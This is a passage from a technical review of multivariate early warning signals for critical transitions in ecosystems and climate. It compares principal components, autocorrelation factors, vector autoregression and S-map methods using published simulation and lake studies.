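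Lv and colleagues also propose using the relative depth of the basins of attraction as an indicator, which avoids having to choose a species. In their simulations, it gave an earlier warning than variance or autocorrelation. But they computed it from the model's equations. Nobody has such equations for a real meadow, and reconstructing the indicator from field data would require frequent samples of every species.

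### Letting the data choose

Ghadami, Chen and Epureanu (2020), in *Data-driven identification of reliable sensor species to predict regime shifts*, estimate the loadings from measurements, without a model. They simulated a chain of four competing species whose slow direction at the tipping point is (−0.002, 0.734, −0.661, 0.158). As expected, the variance of species 2 and 3 rose clearly before the transition in most of 100 runs, while species 1 and 4 were unreliable. The loading of species 4 is about a fifth that of species 2, so the signal in its variance is about 5 percent as large. Measurement errors of 3 percent were enough to disrupt its trend, even with frequent sampling and long windows.

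To find the loadings, Ghadami and colleagues borrowed a method that engineers use to study how structures vibrate. It relies on the fact that, if the noise is uncorrelated over time, the correlation between one species now and another species later fades with the delay in the same way as a real disturbance would. The method has three steps:

1. Compute these correlations for many pairs of species and many delays, and arrange them in one large matrix.
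2. Keep only the strongest components of this matrix, since the weak ones mostly come from measurement noise.
3. Find the smaller matrix that carries the correlations forward by one time step. Its eigenvalues give the recovery rates, and its eigenvectors lead to the loadings of the species.

The four-species chain transitions when the stress parameter reaches 6.8. Data recorded at 4.5 were enough to rank species 2 first, species 3 second and species 1 last.

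In a larger test, Ghadami and colleagues used the harvested population from the first section, spread over a grid of 25 connected patches with different growth and harvest rates. They compared the five patches with the largest estimated loadings with 200 random sets of five. Across 400 simulations, half of which approached the tipping point, the selected patches gave the best separation between the simulations that approached it and those that did not.

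These results come from simulations with weak noise, and the ranking requires measuring every candidate species for a while. Ghadami and colleagues also acknowledge a more serious problem, which is that the slowest direction during the measurements may not be the one that later loses stability. This happens in the model of Boerlijst and colleagues. At μ_P = 0.50, its slowest direction is the oscillation, in which the predators take part about four-fifths as strongly as the juveniles. A ranking made at that point would make predators look like a good second choice, although they give almost no warning at the tipping point. Repeating the ranking as conditions change would reveal the switch, but only late, and would require continuing to measure every candidate species.

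### Evidence from two lakes

Experiments on whole ecosystems are rare. In one, described in *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011), Stephen Carpenter and colleagues gradually added top predators to a lake over three years to destabilise its food web, and monitored a neighbouring lake for comparison. Warning signals appeared in the manipulated lake more than a year before the shift was complete. This is good evidence that warning signals can appear in a real food web, and the second lake makes it unlikely that the weather caused them. The lead time slightly overstates how early the warning came, though, because the food web was already reorganising when the signals appeared.

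*Prolonged Instability Prior to a Regime Shift* (2014) compares individual species over a much longer record, that of the diatoms in Foy Lake, single-celled algae whose community changed abruptly about 1,300 years ago. The variance of several species rose before the change, but most species gave no warning. *Cymbella cymbiformis* would have been a good species to watch, while the variance of *Amphora veneta* was unrelated to the shift. The paper concludes that nobody could have known beforehand which species to choose, and that a good indicator in Foy Lake may be useless in another lake. With so many species, a few would show rising variance by chance, so even the apparent successes are somewhat doubtful.

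### Are early warning signals universal?

Boerlijst and colleagues propose rejecting the hypothesis that universal early warning signals precede catastrophic shifts. They accept that slowing down occurs at every saddle-node bifurcation, but they object to the assumption that it must show up in the populations people count. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes describe the usual signals as necessary but not sufficient conditions for an approaching transition. Recovery in some direction must slow at a saddle-node bifurcation, but the variance of a particular species need not rise, as the predators show.

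The juveniles give a clear warning in two of the four noise treatments. When only the adults are disturbed, no population or combination of populations contains the signal. An experimenter could still find it by adding some juveniles and timing how long it takes their numbers to return to normal. At μ_P = 0.55, this would take about 20 time units, while the oscillation dies out in about two.

How much this matters in practice depends on what disturbs real populations. Juveniles presumably have good and bad years of their own, so complete silence is probably uncommon. The adults and predators, however, don't need any special kind of noise to stay silent. Boerlijst and colleagues therefore seem to be right about monitoring programmes that rely on whichever species someone already counts, though they leave open how common such cases are in nature. They also say that predicting a collapse takes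 detailed knowledge of the approaching bifurcation, which ecologists often obtain only afterwards. The results of Ghadami and colleagues suggest that this claim is too pessimistic for systems in which researchers can measure every species well, but it was true of the diatoms in Foy Lake.

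## Do principal components and autocorrelation factors find the slow direction?

Principal component analysis and maximum autocorrelation factor analysis are standard methods for finding the slow direction, and both are older and simpler than the one Ghadami and colleagues borrowed from engineers. Both take many series measured at the same times and return weighted combinations of them. The first principal component is the combination with the largest variance, and the first maximum autocorrelation factor is the one with the highest lag-1 autocorrelation.

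### Why the direction of largest variance should be the slow one

Principal component analysis starts from the covariance matrix, which holds the variance of every series and the covariance of every pair. The first principal component is the eigenvector of this matrix with the largest eigenvalue. Its entries are weights, one for each series. Among all sets of weights whose squares add up to 1, these give the weighted sum with the largest variance, which equals the eigenvalue. Computing this sum at each moment gives a single new series, the projection, which an analyst can treat like any other series.

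The variance formula in the second section implies that, near a tipping point, one part of the covariance matrix grows as 1/|λ| while the rest stays bounded. The growing part has variance only along the slow direction, so the first principal component turns towards that direction. Suppose that only x receives noise in the earlier example with x and y, where the slow direction is the one in which x and y rise equally. The first component points 34 degrees away from the slow direction at a coupling of 0.2, 11 degrees away at 0.45, and 1 degree away at 0.54, just short of the tipping point at 0.55.

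*Eigenvalues of the covariance matrix as early warning signals for critical transitions* (Chen, O'Dea and colleagues, 2019) proves this in general and proposes two warning signals. The first is the largest eigenvalue. The second is its share of the total, calculated as the largest eigenvalue divided by the square root of the sum of all the squared eigenvalues. The absorption ratio, used in finance, is a similar share. As the tipping point approaches, the first signal grows without limit and the second approaches 100 percent.

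They tested both on three simulated ecosystems, each a grid of 400 connected cells with slightly different properties. Both signals rose in all three. In the harvested population from the first section, they rose more consistently than the variance, the skewness and the correlation between neighbouring cells, each computed from one snapshot of the grid at a time. The eigenvector also indicated which region was closest to instability on its own, because its largest entries lay there.

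Chen and colleagues also simulated a grid with no tipping point, in which each cell followed the changing condition at its own pace. The cells drifted apart, so the variance across the grid rose, with a Kendall's tau above 0.74, although nothing was slowing down. The largest eigenvalue stayed level because it measures how each cell fluctuates around its own average. Detrending the data first also removed the false alarm in the variance across the grid.

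Every cell in these simulations received independent noise of the same strength. Chen and colleagues show that other kinds of noise do not change the result as long as the disturbances are not concentrated on one patch, but they show this only for systems close enough to the tipping point.

### Degenerate fingerprinting

Held and Kleinen (2004), in *Detection of climate system bifurcations by degenerate fingerprinting*, combined the first principal component with a measurement of the recovery rate. In climate research, fingerprinting usually means looking for a pattern of change in a direction where natural variability is small. They called their method "degenerate" because this is impossible near a tipping point, where the pattern of interest is also the pattern of largest natural variability.

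They tested the method on the Atlantic overturning circulation in CLIMBER2, a climate model of intermediate complexity. In this model the circulation shuts down if enough fresh water enters the North Atlantic. They ran it for 5,000 years at each of six levels of fresh water, with random variation added, and proceeded as follows:

1. Take the run closest to the shutdown and compute the first principal component of the salinity across the Atlantic.
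2. Project the salinity in every run onto this one pattern.
3. Combine the projected series into steps of 50 years, long enough for faster fluctuations to die out within a step but short compared with the slow recovery.
4. Subtract a linear trend and compute the lag-1 autocorrelation.
5. Convert the autocorrelation into a recovery rate k, using the formula from the first section with Δt = 50 years.

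They also checked whether each series behaved like a single slowly recovering variable, and dropped those that did not.

The strength of the circulation was a poor guide to its distance from shutdown. When Held and Kleinen varied the strength of mixing in the model ocean, whose true value is uncertain, the same circulation strength could correspond to very different distances. The recovery rate, however, falls to zero at shutdown in every version of the model. Held and Kleinen estimated that measuring this rate from a 10,000-year record would reduce the uncertainty about the distance by a factor of two to six.

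In a separate run of 50,000 years, carbon dioxide rose slowly from 280 to 800 parts per million until the circulation collapsed. The circulation's strength declined in almost a straight line beforehand, with no sign of a threshold. The autocorrelation of the projected salinity rose noisily, and a straight line fitted to it reached 1 at about the time of the collapse, within the margin of error.

The test favoured the method because Held and Kleinen took the pattern from a run close to the shutdown, and nobody has such a run for the real ocean. A pattern from a model could be used instead, but when they applied the pattern from the standard model to a version with different mixing, the estimated recovery rate did not fall as close to zero at the threshold. They attribute this to the mismatch between the pattern and that version.

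The amount of data is an even bigger obstacle. For a relative error e in the recovery rate, the record must be longer than

T = 2/(k e²)

With a recovery time of 500 years, typical of the run that ended in collapse, reducing the error to 20 percent takes 25,000 years of data. A 10,000-year record leaves an error of about 32 percent. In *A modified method for detecting incipient bifurcations in a dynamical system*, Livina and Lenton (2007) replaced the autocorrelation in the method with detrended fluctuation analysis, which measures how fluctuations grow with the length of the time segment. They report better estimates of short-term decay, especially in climate records, where correlations tend to fade slowly.

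### Autocorrelation factors

Maximum autocorrelation factors avoid variance altogether. Researchers developed them to clean up satellite signals sent over several channels, according to *Macro-Scale Patterns in Upwelling/Downwelling Activity at North American West Coast*, and later used them to extract slow changes common to many climate or fisheries records.

The first step is to whiten the data by rotating and rescaling them so that the series are uncorrelated and every combination with a weight vector of length 1 has variance 1. The next step is to take first differences, the changes from each measurement to the next. For a series with variance 1 and lag-1 autocorrelation ρ, the differences have variance 2(1 − ρ), so the combination whose differences have the smallest variance has the highest autocorrelation. Its weights are given by the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue of the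 covariance matrix of the differences. Undoing the whitening turns these into weights on the original series.

Weinans, Lever and colleagues (2019), in *Finding the direction of lowest resilience in multivariate complex systems*, checked whether disturbances in this direction take longest to fade. They used three models: a harvested population in three connected patches, vegetation and rainfall in four regions of the Sahara, and a network of five genes. They computed the factors from noisy simulations, then switched off the noise, pushed each model in the direction of each factor and timed the recovery. They also tried 1,000 random directions.

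In the first two models, the first factor was the direction of slowest recovery. In the gene network, recovery was slower along the first factor than along the other factors, but slower still along some of the random directions. That network is reactive, meaning some disturbances grow before they decay, and it spirals back to its steady state. A high autocorrelation over one time step is then a poorer predictor of how long the whole return will take.

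Weinans and colleagues also used the three-patch model to test how unequal noise affects the two methods. Both found the slow direction when the noise was equal in every patch. Autocorrelation factors were usually more accurate when the noise was moderately unequal, and both methods failed when the noise levels were very different. When only one patch had noise, the first autocorrelation factor pointed to the other two. This makes sense because disturbances reach those patches only through migration, which smooths the fluctuations there and raises their autocorrelation at short lags.

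Both methods need a lot of data. The estimated directions took about 60,000 points to stabilize in the patch and Sahara models, and about 20,000 in the gene network. Some of these points were redundant because the sampling was finer than necessary. Wider spacing made the autocorrelation factors inaccurate but did not affect the principal components, which do not depend on the order of the measurements.

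### An example in which each method fails

Take two variables that don't affect each other. The fast one has a variance of 10 and a recovery rate of 5, and neither changes. The slow one approaches a tipping point, so its recovery rate falls from 1 to 0.1 and its variance rises from 1 to 10. With one time unit between measurements and plenty of data, the two methods give:

| Recovery rate of the slow variable | Its variance | First component's share of total variance | Autocorrelation of the first component | Autocorrelation of the first factor |
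|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 91% | 0.007 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 83% | 0.007 | 0.61 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 67% | 0.007 | 0.82 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 50% | tie | 0.90 |

The first principal component is the fast variable until the two variances are equal. If the slow variable follows the fold equation, they become equal when the condition has covered 99 percent of the distance to the tipping point. Until then, degenerate fingerprinting would give a constant autocorrelation of almost zero. The largest eigenvalue would also stay constant, and its share of the total would fall, as if the system were becoming more stable. The proof by Chen and colleagues still holds, but the share starts to rise only in the last 1 percent of the distance.

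The first autocorrelation factor is the slow variable from the start. After whitening, both variables have a variance of 1, so the size of the fast fluctuations no longer matters.

Whitening causes the opposite failure when there is a slow change that has nothing to do with stability. Suppose one of the measuring instruments also drifts, with an error variance of only 0.1 and a recovery rate of 0.01. The drift has an autocorrelation of 0.99, so it becomes the first factor, however small its variance. An analyst might read the high autocorrelation as a sign of imminent collapse, or might see that it never changes and conclude that the system is not losing stability. The variable that is losing stability stays in the second factor until its recovery rate falls below 0.01, when 99.99 percent of the distance has been covered. The drift hardly affects the first principal component, because its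 variance is so small.

An analyst can guard against this by following several factors, not just the first. The drift's autocorrelation stays at 0.99, while the second factor's rises from 0.37 to 0.90. The analyst still needs to know something about the system to decide which slow changes are harmless.

### Thirteen indicators compared

Weinans, Quax and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the performance of multivariate indicators of resilience loss*, compared thirteen indicators in simulated communities of plants and pollinators. One community had four species and two had twenty. At the tipping point, all the species died out in one of the larger communities, but only five pollinator species did in the other. They worsened conditions in 50 steps, took 10,000 measurements at each step, and scored each indicator by Kendall's tau between it and the worsening condition. In the four-species model,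 the slowest recovery rate fell from 0.45 to 0.15, so the test covered the approach to the tipping point but not the range very close to it.

With these generous data and equal noise on every species, nearly all the indicators rose. Weinans and colleagues then made the data worse in several ways:

| Change | Indicators that did best | Indicators that did worst |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 measurements per step | Average autocorrelation and average variance of the species | First component's share of variance; average correlation between species |
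| 100 time units between measurements instead of 0.1 | Average variance | All those based on autocorrelation |
| Measurement errors | Autocorrelation of the first factor; average autocorrelation; average variance | Mutual information |
| Noise proportional to each species' abundance | Most of those based on autocorrelation | Nearly all those based on variance |

(Mutual information measures how much one value reveals about the next, without assuming any particular relationship between them.)

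The failure in the second row was inevitable, because the slowest recovery in the four-species model takes at most about seven time units, so nothing remains of a disturbance after 100. The last row matters more in practice, because abundances change as conditions worsen, which changes the noise and therefore the variance. In the twenty-species communities, the changing noise also made degenerate fingerprinting fail. Although that method ends with an autocorrelation, its first step relies on the covariance matrix.

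Simple averages did surprisingly well against methods designed to find the slow direction. When a whole community collapses and every species receives the same noise, most species probably carry some of the signal, and averaging reduces the error in each estimate. *Using covariance of node states to design early warning signals* (2025) reports a related result for networks, where using the covariances between nodes did no better than using their variances alone. But the averages lost their advantage in the community where only five pollinators died out. With short records, all the indicators did poorly there, and the better ones included the highest variance or autocorrelation in any single species.

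Weinans and colleagues also repeated the analysis with every possible half of the species. In the partial collapse, the result depended on how many of the pollinators that would collapse were in the half observed. With some halves, the community even appeared to be becoming more stable. The best halves gave better results than the complete set because they left out species that played no part in the collapse, so adding more series to an analysis can make it worse.

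The 2021 paper recommends indicators based on principal components or autocorrelation factors for finding which variables a tipping point would affect, but not for predicting whether one is coming, because some of them failed when species were missing. Ruling out the autocorrelation of the first factor for prediction seems a little too strict, since it was among the better indicators in several of the tests. The smallest eigenvalue from the factor calculation was one of the indicators that failed, but it should equal 2(1 − ρ), where ρ is the autocorrelation of the first factor, so it's hard to see why the two should perform differently.

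### Choices that change the answer

Principal components depend on the units of measurement. Recording a fish stock in kilograms instead of tonnes multiplies its variance by a million and makes it the first component of almost any dataset. Held and Kleinen avoided this problem because all their series were salinities. Researchers usually avoid it by dividing each series by its standard deviation. *Choosing observables that capture critical slowing down before tipping points* (Lohmann and Gottwald, 2025) does this before applying diffusion maps, a nonlinear way of finding slow observables.

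Rescaling helps if several series share the slow fluctuations, because the correlation between the series still makes those fluctuations stand out. It doesn't help with the two unrelated variables in the table above, because both would then have a variance of 1 and chance would determine the first component. Rescaling separately in every window also removes any rise in the variance of individual series, so it's better to keep each series' scale fixed for the whole record. Autocorrelation factors don't depend on the units, because whitening cancels any rescaling.

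Detrending matters for both methods. A large steady trend in one series can dominate the first principal component, and even a small one can dominate the first autocorrelation factor. Subtracting a straight line removes a steady trend but not an irregular drift. A more flexible filter removes the drift too, but it may also remove the warning signal.

The analyst must also decide whether to compute the direction once or recompute it in every window. A recomputed direction can jump. In the two-variable example, the first component switches from the fast to the slow variable at the end, and the autocorrelation of the projection jumps from about zero to 0.9. Keeping the direction fixed avoids this but can create a false trend. Suppose that 100 unrelated series have a constant variance of 1 and no autocorrelation, and that each window contains 200 measurements. The first component in any one window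 has a variance of about 2.9 by chance, because it is chosen to have the largest variance in that window. The standard formula for this variance, with p series and n measurements, is (1 + √(p/n))². The same weights give a variance of about 1 in any non-overlapping window.

Applying the direction from the last window to the whole record will therefore make the variance appear to nearly triple, even in a stable system. Using the direction from the first window produces an equally false decline. One solution is to use part of the record to find the direction and look for trends only in the rest. Another is to apply the whole procedure, including the choice of direction, to artificial data from a stable system. Chen and colleagues reduced the inflation of the largest eigenvalues by using a shrinkage estimate, which blends the measured covariance matrix with a simpler one.

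### Plankton in nine lakes

O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, tested these methods on plankton records from nine lakes around the world. They first looked for abrupt shifts that showed signs of a tipping point, such as two distinct states and a jump in response to a small change in conditions. They found four, each in a different lake and in either the plant or the animal plankton. This gave 44 series that led up to a critical transition and 242 that did not. O'Brien and colleagues call this classification a best guess, because observations alone cannot establish the mechanism.

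They compared indicators computed from one series, indicators computed from several, and EWSNet, a neural network trained on simulated transitions. They computed the indicators with both the usual moving window and an expanding one, which keeps all the earlier data and gives a warning when the indicator rises more than two standard deviations above its running average. For each type of method, they used the detrending and seasonal correction that worked best in the lakes with transitions, so any bias in the results probably favors the methods.

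Indicators from several series with an expanding window did best, classifying monthly series correctly with a probability of 0.59 and yearly series with a probability of 0.71. With single series, the probabilities were 0.57 and 0.67. All four 95 percent intervals included 0.5, the value expected by chance, and the interval for the best result ran from 0.47 to 0.87. Single-series indicators with a moving window scored only 0.29 on yearly data, and EWSNet scored about 0.41 on both monthly and yearly data.

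EWSNet's average combines two very different rates: in its standard form, it correctly classified 92 percent of the monthly series that led to a transition but only 20 percent of those that did not. At these rates, 44 series of the first kind and 242 of the second would produce about 40 correct warnings and 194 false ones. About 17 percent of warnings would then be correct, compared with the 15 percent of all series that led to a transition. A version trained on rescaled data missed most of the transitions instead. O'Brien and colleagues had not tuned the network to lakes, although its developers recommend such tuning.

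The eigenvalue from the autocorrelation factors was the most balanced single indicator, although it had done poorly in the plant–pollinator simulations. It was right for 62 percent of the monthly and 70 percent of the yearly series that led to a transition, and for about half of the series that did not. The variance of the first principal component did well before transitions but gave too many false alarms in series without one.

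Multivariate methods did better in *Multivariate resilience indicators to anticipate vector-borne disease outbreaks*, a case study of West Nile virus, where they lost less of their performance than single-series indicators as data points were removed or fewer cases were observed. The lake records were probably too short for either method to find a direction. O'Brien and colleagues cut the yearly series off before the transitions, which left between 9 and 30 measurements, with a median of 17, while the median number of plant plankton genera in a lake was 22. With fewer measurements than series, some combinations of the series have a sample variance of zero, and whitening the data would mean dividing by zero.

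## How can the dominant eigenvalue be estimated from many series at once?

An analyst can use principal components or autocorrelation factors to pick out one combination of series, then measure how fast that combination recovers. Alternatively, the analyst can estimate how every series affects every other and calculate all the recovery rates and their directions from those estimates. The second method avoids guessing which direction is slow, but it requires estimating far more parameters from the same records.

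### The model and its fit

The standard choice is the first-order multivariate autoregressive model, also known as a vector autoregression:

x(t+1) = A x(t) + noise

Here x(t) is the list of variables at time t, each given as its difference from its average. The entry in row i and column j of the matrix A is the effect of one extra unit of variable j on variable i one time step Δt later. If the system follows the continuous equation of the second section, A equals exp(JΔt). A then has the same eigenvectors as the Jacobian J, and an eigenvalue a of A corresponds to a recovery rate of −ln(a)/Δt. The recovery rate is zero at the tipping point, where a = 1.

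Fitting the model takes one ordinary regression per variable, of its next value on the current values of all the variables. For all the variables together, the least-squares estimate is

A = C₁C₀⁻¹

where C₀ is the covariance matrix and C₁ holds the covariance of each series with every series one step earlier. With a single series, this is just the lag-1 autocorrelation.

Suppose the fit gives a matrix A with rows (0.5, 0.3) and (0.2, 0.6) for two variables x and y. Its eigenvalues are 0.8 and 0.3. In the slow direction, x and y change by the same amount. A disturbance in this direction shrinks by 20 percent at each step, so it halves in about 3.1 steps, and its recovery time, 1/k, is 4.5 steps. A disturbance in the other direction, in which x rises by 3 while y falls by 2, shrinks by 70 percent at each step.

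Either series alone would underestimate the recovery time. If x and y receive independent noise of equal strength, their lag-1 autocorrelations are 0.64 and 0.69, because each series mixes slow and fast fluctuations. The one-variable formula then gives recovery times of 2.2 and 2.7 steps, a little over half the true value.

The combination 2x + 3y avoids the problem because its next value is exactly 0.8 times its current value, plus noise. The weights 2 and 3 form the left eigenvector of A, and someone who already knew them could estimate the eigenvalue from this one series without estimating the matrix. With 100 measurements, the standard error of the estimated 0.8 is about 0.06 whether or not the weights are known, so in two dimensions not knowing them barely reduces precision. The estimate is still imprecise, since its 95 percent range of 0.68 to 0.92 corresponds to recovery times between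 2.6 and 12 steps.

### Plankton in three lakes

Ives, Dennis and colleagues (2003), in *Estimating Community Stability and Ecological Interactions from Time-Series Data*, showed how to measure the stability of an ecological community with this model. They used weekly summer samples from three lakes between 1991 and 1996 and sorted the plankton into four groups: large algae, small algae, the water flea *Daphnia* and other animal plankton. Experimenters added nutrients to two of the lakes. They had also removed the bass from one of these, so minnows, which eat animal plankton, came to dominate. The model included nutrients and fish as outside influences so that A would describe only how the plankton themselves recover.

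The largest eigenvalue was 0.93 in the lake with many plankton-eating fish and 0.74 in the other two. A disturbance therefore took nearly ten weeks to halve in the first lake and a little over two weeks in the others. The difference came from *Daphnia*, whose deviations from normal carried over almost entirely from one week to the next. The 95 percent interval for the 0.93 estimate ran from 0.88 to 0.96, which corresponds to halving times of about 5 to 17 weeks, and did not overlap with the intervals for the other lakes.

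This is good evidence that the method can detect a real difference in recovery between communities. It is weaker evidence about early warning, because Ives and colleagues compared lakes rather than following one towards a tipping point. The fitted model explained 91 percent of the variance in *Daphnia* but only 17 percent of the variance in its weekly changes. The first figure would be high for any slowly varying series, so the second better tests whether A describes real interactions.

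### Eigenvalues that point to oscillation

The eigenvalues of A can be complex, in which case they come in pairs. The magnitude of a complex eigenvalue gives the recovery rate as before, and its angle is how far the oscillation advances in one time step. For example, with a magnitude of 0.9 and an angle of 0.5 radians, a disturbance shrinks by 10 percent per step while it oscillates with a period of about 12.6 steps.

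In *Detection of bifurcations in noisy coupled systems from multiple time series*, Williamson and Lenton (2015) proposed tracking both the recovery rate and the frequency in a moving window, since together they narrow down what kind of transition is coming. They tested this on two simulated systems, each with two variables. In one, a steady state gives way to a small regular oscillation (a Hopf bifurcation). With only 60 measurements per window, the estimated recovery rate fell towards zero and the frequency hardly changed, as theory predicts.

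Their other system was a frictionless oscillator, x″ = a − x², whose resting state disappears when a reaches zero. Its disturbances never decay, so it has no recovery rate to track. They oscillate at a frequency of (4a)^¼, and the estimates followed the decline in this frequency. When a has fallen by 90 percent, the frequency has fallen by 44 percent.

Williamson and Lenton add that a little friction makes no significant difference. This is true for most of the approach to the fold, but not at the very end. With friction, the system behaves like the ball in the flattening bowl of the second section. Its recovery rate stays at half the friction until the oscillation stops, then falls to zero as at any fold. With a friction of 0.1, the oscillation stops only when a is below two millionths, so the frequency is still the more useful number. The variance of the ball's position also rises before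 the fold, so an ordinary indicator would have given some warning here too, but it would not have revealed the mechanism.

In *Early warnings of critical transitions through vector autoregression*, Hobden, Ritchie and Ashwin (2026) apply the same idea to systems with widely different timescales, where oscillations can obscure the usual rise in variance and autocorrelation. They estimate several eigenvalues from several series to judge both the system's stability and the type of bifurcation.

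Eigenvalues cannot show whether a Hopf bifurcation will lead to a small, harmless oscillation or send the system to a distant state, because they behave identically in both cases. The outcome depends on nonlinear terms that a linear model leaves out. Williamson and Lenton give the example of the Lorenz equations, a simple model of atmospheric convection. The eigenvalues would correctly indicate that a spiral towards a steady state was about to become unstable, but not that chaos would follow. According to *Early Warning Signals for Bifurcations Embedded in High Dimensions* (2024), telling abrupt transitions from harmless ones remains an open problem.

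### What each extra series costs

With p series, A has p² coefficients, and the covariance matrix of the noise has another p(p + 1)/2 entries. Twenty series require 400 coefficients and 210 noise terms. Williamson and Lenton seem too optimistic when they argue that these counts overstate the problem. They reason that a system of p variables has only p eigenvalues, so the number of data points per free parameter does not depend on p. But the fit must also find the direction that belongs to each eigenvalue, and errors in the directions become errors in the eigenvalues.

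Unrelated series with no memory at all make the cost visible. Every true eigenvalue is then zero, but chance correlations in n measurements produce a largest eigenvalue with a magnitude of roughly √(p/n):

| Number of series | Coefficients in A | Noise terms | Largest eigenvalue by chance, 100 measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 15 | 0.22 |
| 20 | 400 | 210 | 0.45 |
| 50 | 2,500 | 1,275 | 0.71 |

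With 20 series and 50 measurements, the chance value is 0.63. A true eigenvalue of 0.95 would still stand out, but a rise from 0.3 to 0.6, where an early warning should begin, would be hard to detect. When there are fewer measurements than series, as in many of the yearly lake records that O'Brien and colleagues studied, infinitely many matrices fit the data perfectly.

Short records also make estimates of large eigenvalues too low. For a single series with a true autocorrelation of a, the estimate from n measurements is too low by about (1 + 3a)/n on average. With a = 0.9 and n = 50, the average estimate is about 0.83, which implies a recovery time of 5.2 steps when the true value is 9.5. The bias is largest in slow systems, where a warning is most needed.

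### Three ways to estimate less

A penalised regression keeps coefficients small unless the data strongly support larger ones. This shrinks the eigenvalues that arise by chance, but it also shrinks those that reflect the system's actual dynamics. If the penalty shrinks every coefficient in the two-variable example by 10 percent, the estimated dominant eigenvalue drops from 0.8 to 0.72 and the estimated recovery time from 4.5 steps to 3.0.

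The amount of shrinkage can also change over time. Ridge regression, a common form of penalized regression, multiplies the autocorrelation of a single series by s/(s + κ), where s is the variance of the series and κ is the strength of the penalty. If the true autocorrelation stays at 0.8, κ is 0.5, and stronger noise raises the variance from 1 to 4, the estimate rises from 0.53 to 0.71 although recovery has not slowed. Autocorrelation does not normally depend on noise strength, but a fixed penalty makes the estimate depend on it. Rescaling the series to the same variance in every window removes this dependence.

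Another option is to reduce the data to a few principal components and fit the model to those. This works if the slow direction has a large variance. In the previous section's example, the fast variable has ten times the variance of the slow one, so keeping only the first component would discard the slow variable. Fitting the model to both variables gives the correct eigenvalues whatever the variance of each variable.

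The analyst can also set a coefficient to zero when two variables are known not to affect each other directly. Ives and colleagues assumed, for example, that *Daphnia* and the other animal plankton interact only through the algae they both eat. They also set any coefficient with a biologically impossible sign to zero, then searched for the model that best balanced fit against the number of coefficients. There were 48 possible interactions across the three lakes, and the final model had 12 distinct coefficients.

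Wrongly setting an effect to zero can badly distort the estimate, because slow recovery often comes from feedback between variables, and one missing link breaks the loop. If an analyst of the two-variable example wrongly assumes that y does not affect x, the estimated dominant eigenvalue is 0.64 instead of 0.8, even with unlimited data. The confidence intervals would not reveal the mistake, since they are calculated on the assumption that the chosen model is correct. Ives and colleagues checked for this by comparing their best model with four close competitors. One of their stability measures, which combines all the eigenvalues, differed by at most 3 percent among the five models.

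### Measurement error and missing variables

Measurement error makes a single series look more stable than it is. If s is the true variance and g the variance of the error, the estimated autocorrelation is s/(s + g) times the true one, the same formula as for the ridge penalty. An error with half the variance of the signal lowers an autocorrelation of 0.8 to 0.53 and makes a recovery time of 4.5 steps look like 1.6. With several series, the errors can raise or lower individual coefficients.

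In the three lakes, allowing for measurement error changed the dominant eigenvalue less than the coefficients used to calculate it. Ives and colleagues refitted the model with measurement error set at about twice the level they considered realistic. The estimated effect of *Daphnia* on small algae changed from −0.02 to −0.17, but the dominant eigenvalue only rose from 0.93 to 0.95 in the least stable lake and stayed at 0.74 in the others. They recommend estimating the error from a separate source, even roughly, because ecological series are often too short to estimate it together with the model's other parameters.

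Leaving out a variable is a more serious problem. If nobody measures y in the example, the fit reduces to the autocorrelation of x, which is 0.64. Using longer delays brings the estimate closer to the true eigenvalue, 0.8. The autocorrelation of x at two steps is 0.72 times its value at one step, and at three steps it is 0.77 times its value at two. But correlations at long delays are small and take long records to measure. If the measured variables have no loading on the slow direction, as with the upper lake when the lower one is losing stability, no choice of delay will help.

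An unmeasured outside influence can also add its own slow eigenvalue. The seasons, for instance, change slowly and affect many species at once, so fitting a model without them may lead us to attribute their persistence to the community. Ives and colleagues avoided this problem for nutrients and fish by including them in the model, which is possible only for recorded influences.

### A new Jacobian at every moment

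A single matrix A describes a system that stays near one steady state. Many populations never settle down, and the effect of one species on another may depend on how abundant both are. The usual remedy is a locally weighted regression known as the S-map. To estimate the matrix for a given moment, it repeats the regression on the whole record but gives more weight to past moments when the system was in a similar state. The weight is

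exp(−θd/D)

where d is the distance between the past state and the present one, and D is the average distance. If θ is zero, all moments count equally and the result is the ordinary matrix A. If θ is 2, a state at the average distance counts 14 percent as much as an identical one. Analysts usually choose the θ that gives the best forecasts. A larger θ follows changes in the interactions more closely but uses fewer data for each estimate.

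Ushio, Hsieh and colleagues (2018), in *Fluctuating interaction network and time-varying stability of a natural fish community*, applied this method to 12 years of fortnightly counts in Maizuru Bay, Japan. Among the 15 most common species, they identified only 14 of the 210 possible interactions, which kept the regressions small. These interactions varied in strength over time, and some changed sign. The dominant eigenvalue followed the seasons, and the community was more stable in summer, when there were more species and most interactions were weak. The record contains no known tipping point, so it can't show whether the eigenvalue would have given a warning. It does suggest that the eigenvalue may rise from summer to autumn simply as part of the seasonal cycle.

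Grziwotz, Chang and colleagues (2023) turned the same regression into a warning signal in *Anticipating the occurrence and type of critical transitions*. They track the dominant eigenvalue itself, which has a natural threshold because its magnitude should reach 1 at the transition. Variance has no such threshold. The place where the eigenvalue reaches that magnitude indicates the type:

| Where the eigenvalue ends up | Behaviour just before the transition |
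|---|---|
| +1 | Disturbances fade ever more slowly, as at a fold |
| −1 | The system overshoots at each step, alternating between high and low values |
| A complex pair with magnitude 1 | Disturbances cause longer and longer-lasting oscillations |

They tested this on models with known bifurcations and on several real transitions. The regression can also use delayed copies of one series in place of other variables, which helps when only one series exists. The choice of series still matters, because delayed copies of a variable that carries no warning signal don't carry one either.

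Morr, Riechers and colleagues (2023), in *Anticipating critical transitions in multidimensional systems driven by time- and state-dependent noise*, address a different problem, noise that may change over time or with the state of the system. They fit a multidimensional Langevin equation, which separates a predictable drift from random pushes of varying strength, and assess stability from the drift. They argue that this greatly reduces the risk of false and missed alarms compared with the usual indicators, and that common ways of condensing many series into one can miss the slowing down.

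None of these regressions is practical for a network with hundreds of nodes and an ordinary amount of data. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Early Predictor for the Onset of Critical Transitions in Networked Dynamical Systems*, instead train a neural network to predict the value of the condition at which the transition will occur, without estimating the matrix. Their method does not require knowing the system's links or equations, and observations of a small fraction of the nodes are enough. They report accurate predictions for simulated oscillators, ecosystems and neurons, and an application to vegetation in Africa. However, the method does not give the recovery rate or the slow direction. It also depends on how closely the training examples resemble the real system, which was a problem for the neural network that O'Brien and colleagues tried on lakes.

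### The whole matrix or one good series?

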